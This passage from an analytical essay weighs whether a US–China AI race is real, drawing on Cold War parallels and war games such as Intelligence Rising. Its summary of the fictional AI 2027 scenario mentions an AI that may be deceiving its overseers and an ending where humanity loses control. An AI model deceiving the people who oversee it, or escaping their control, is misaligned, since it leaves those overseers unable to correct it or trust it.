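The strongest reply to the paper is that a threat can be real even if lobbyists profit from it. Warnings of a Soviet hydrogen bomb, for example, were true, even though they helped Lewis Strauss get the American one he wanted. Participants in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* agreed that some people in both countries really do see a race. Yujia He and Richard Heeks reviewed research on the "AI cold war" and found that the main force behind the idea was the belief of officials and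 policy experts that AI is vital to national security, although critics also blamed commercial interests.

Another Cold War warning turned out to be false. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force and its supporters in Congress said that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. This supposed "missile gap" helped the Air Force ask for money and helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency. Satellite photographs of the Soviet launch sites, which did not come from anyone asking for a larger budget, then settled the matter. In September 1961, US intelligence analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the Soviet Union had four.

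Officials have no evidence of a Chinese AGI project as direct as a photograph. They can count chips and large data centres, but they rely heavily on American companies to tell them how far ahead the leading models are, how quickly a rival could catch up, and how dangerous the technology is. A company might exaggerate the danger to win rules that burden smaller competitors, or play it down to avoid rules altogether. To judge for itself, a government would need its own experts and the power to test models before release.

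### Exercises and war games

Researchers can't yet observe governments making decisions about superintelligence, so some use role-playing games instead. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) draws on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, and compete to develop "radically transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

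In the games, players often brought companies and governments together. Those who played the US government typically spent the early turns persuading American companies to join forces or agree on a strategy. In some games, the United States took a majority stake in Microsoft's AI division or partnered with private companies. This fits the prediction that states will take more control as AGI gets closer, although governments in the games gained control more through negotiation than seizure.

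In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. China and Tencent, for example, might discover Alphabet's project and launch a joint cyberattack to halt it or steal the result. Military force usually mattered little until near the end, when China might blockade Taiwan to cut off the American teams' chips. These actions resemble the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, except that the threat of sabotage did not stop the leader from racing. Cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when someone at the top imposed it.

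The AI Futures Project ran about 25 similar exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario it published in April 2025. In the story, a small committee of company executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using an AI that may be deceiving them, with China only months behind. In one ending the committee continues and humanity loses control, and in the other the committee slows down. The project made up both endings, so the story illustrates how few people might make the decision but isn't evidence of what they would do.

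Behaviour in a game is weak evidence of how real leaders would act. The designers decide whether transformative AI is possible, how much it helps the winner and how likely it is to go wrong, and each choice can push players towards racing or restraint. Teams in Intelligence Rising also have victory conditions, so a team that is about to lose has a strong incentive to attack, and its players do not have to live with a war afterwards. People who volunteer for an exercise about AI risk may also know more about the danger than most presidents, or be more curious to see what happens. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors rely largely on the memories of the people who ran the games, and striking endings are easier to remember.

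Real officials have sometimes played such games, but the lesson may not last. In September 1964 senior American officials and officers took part in Sigma II-64, a Pentagon war game about Vietnam. The game suggested that bombing would not make North Vietnam give up and that the United States would be drawn into a larger war. Six months later the United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam.
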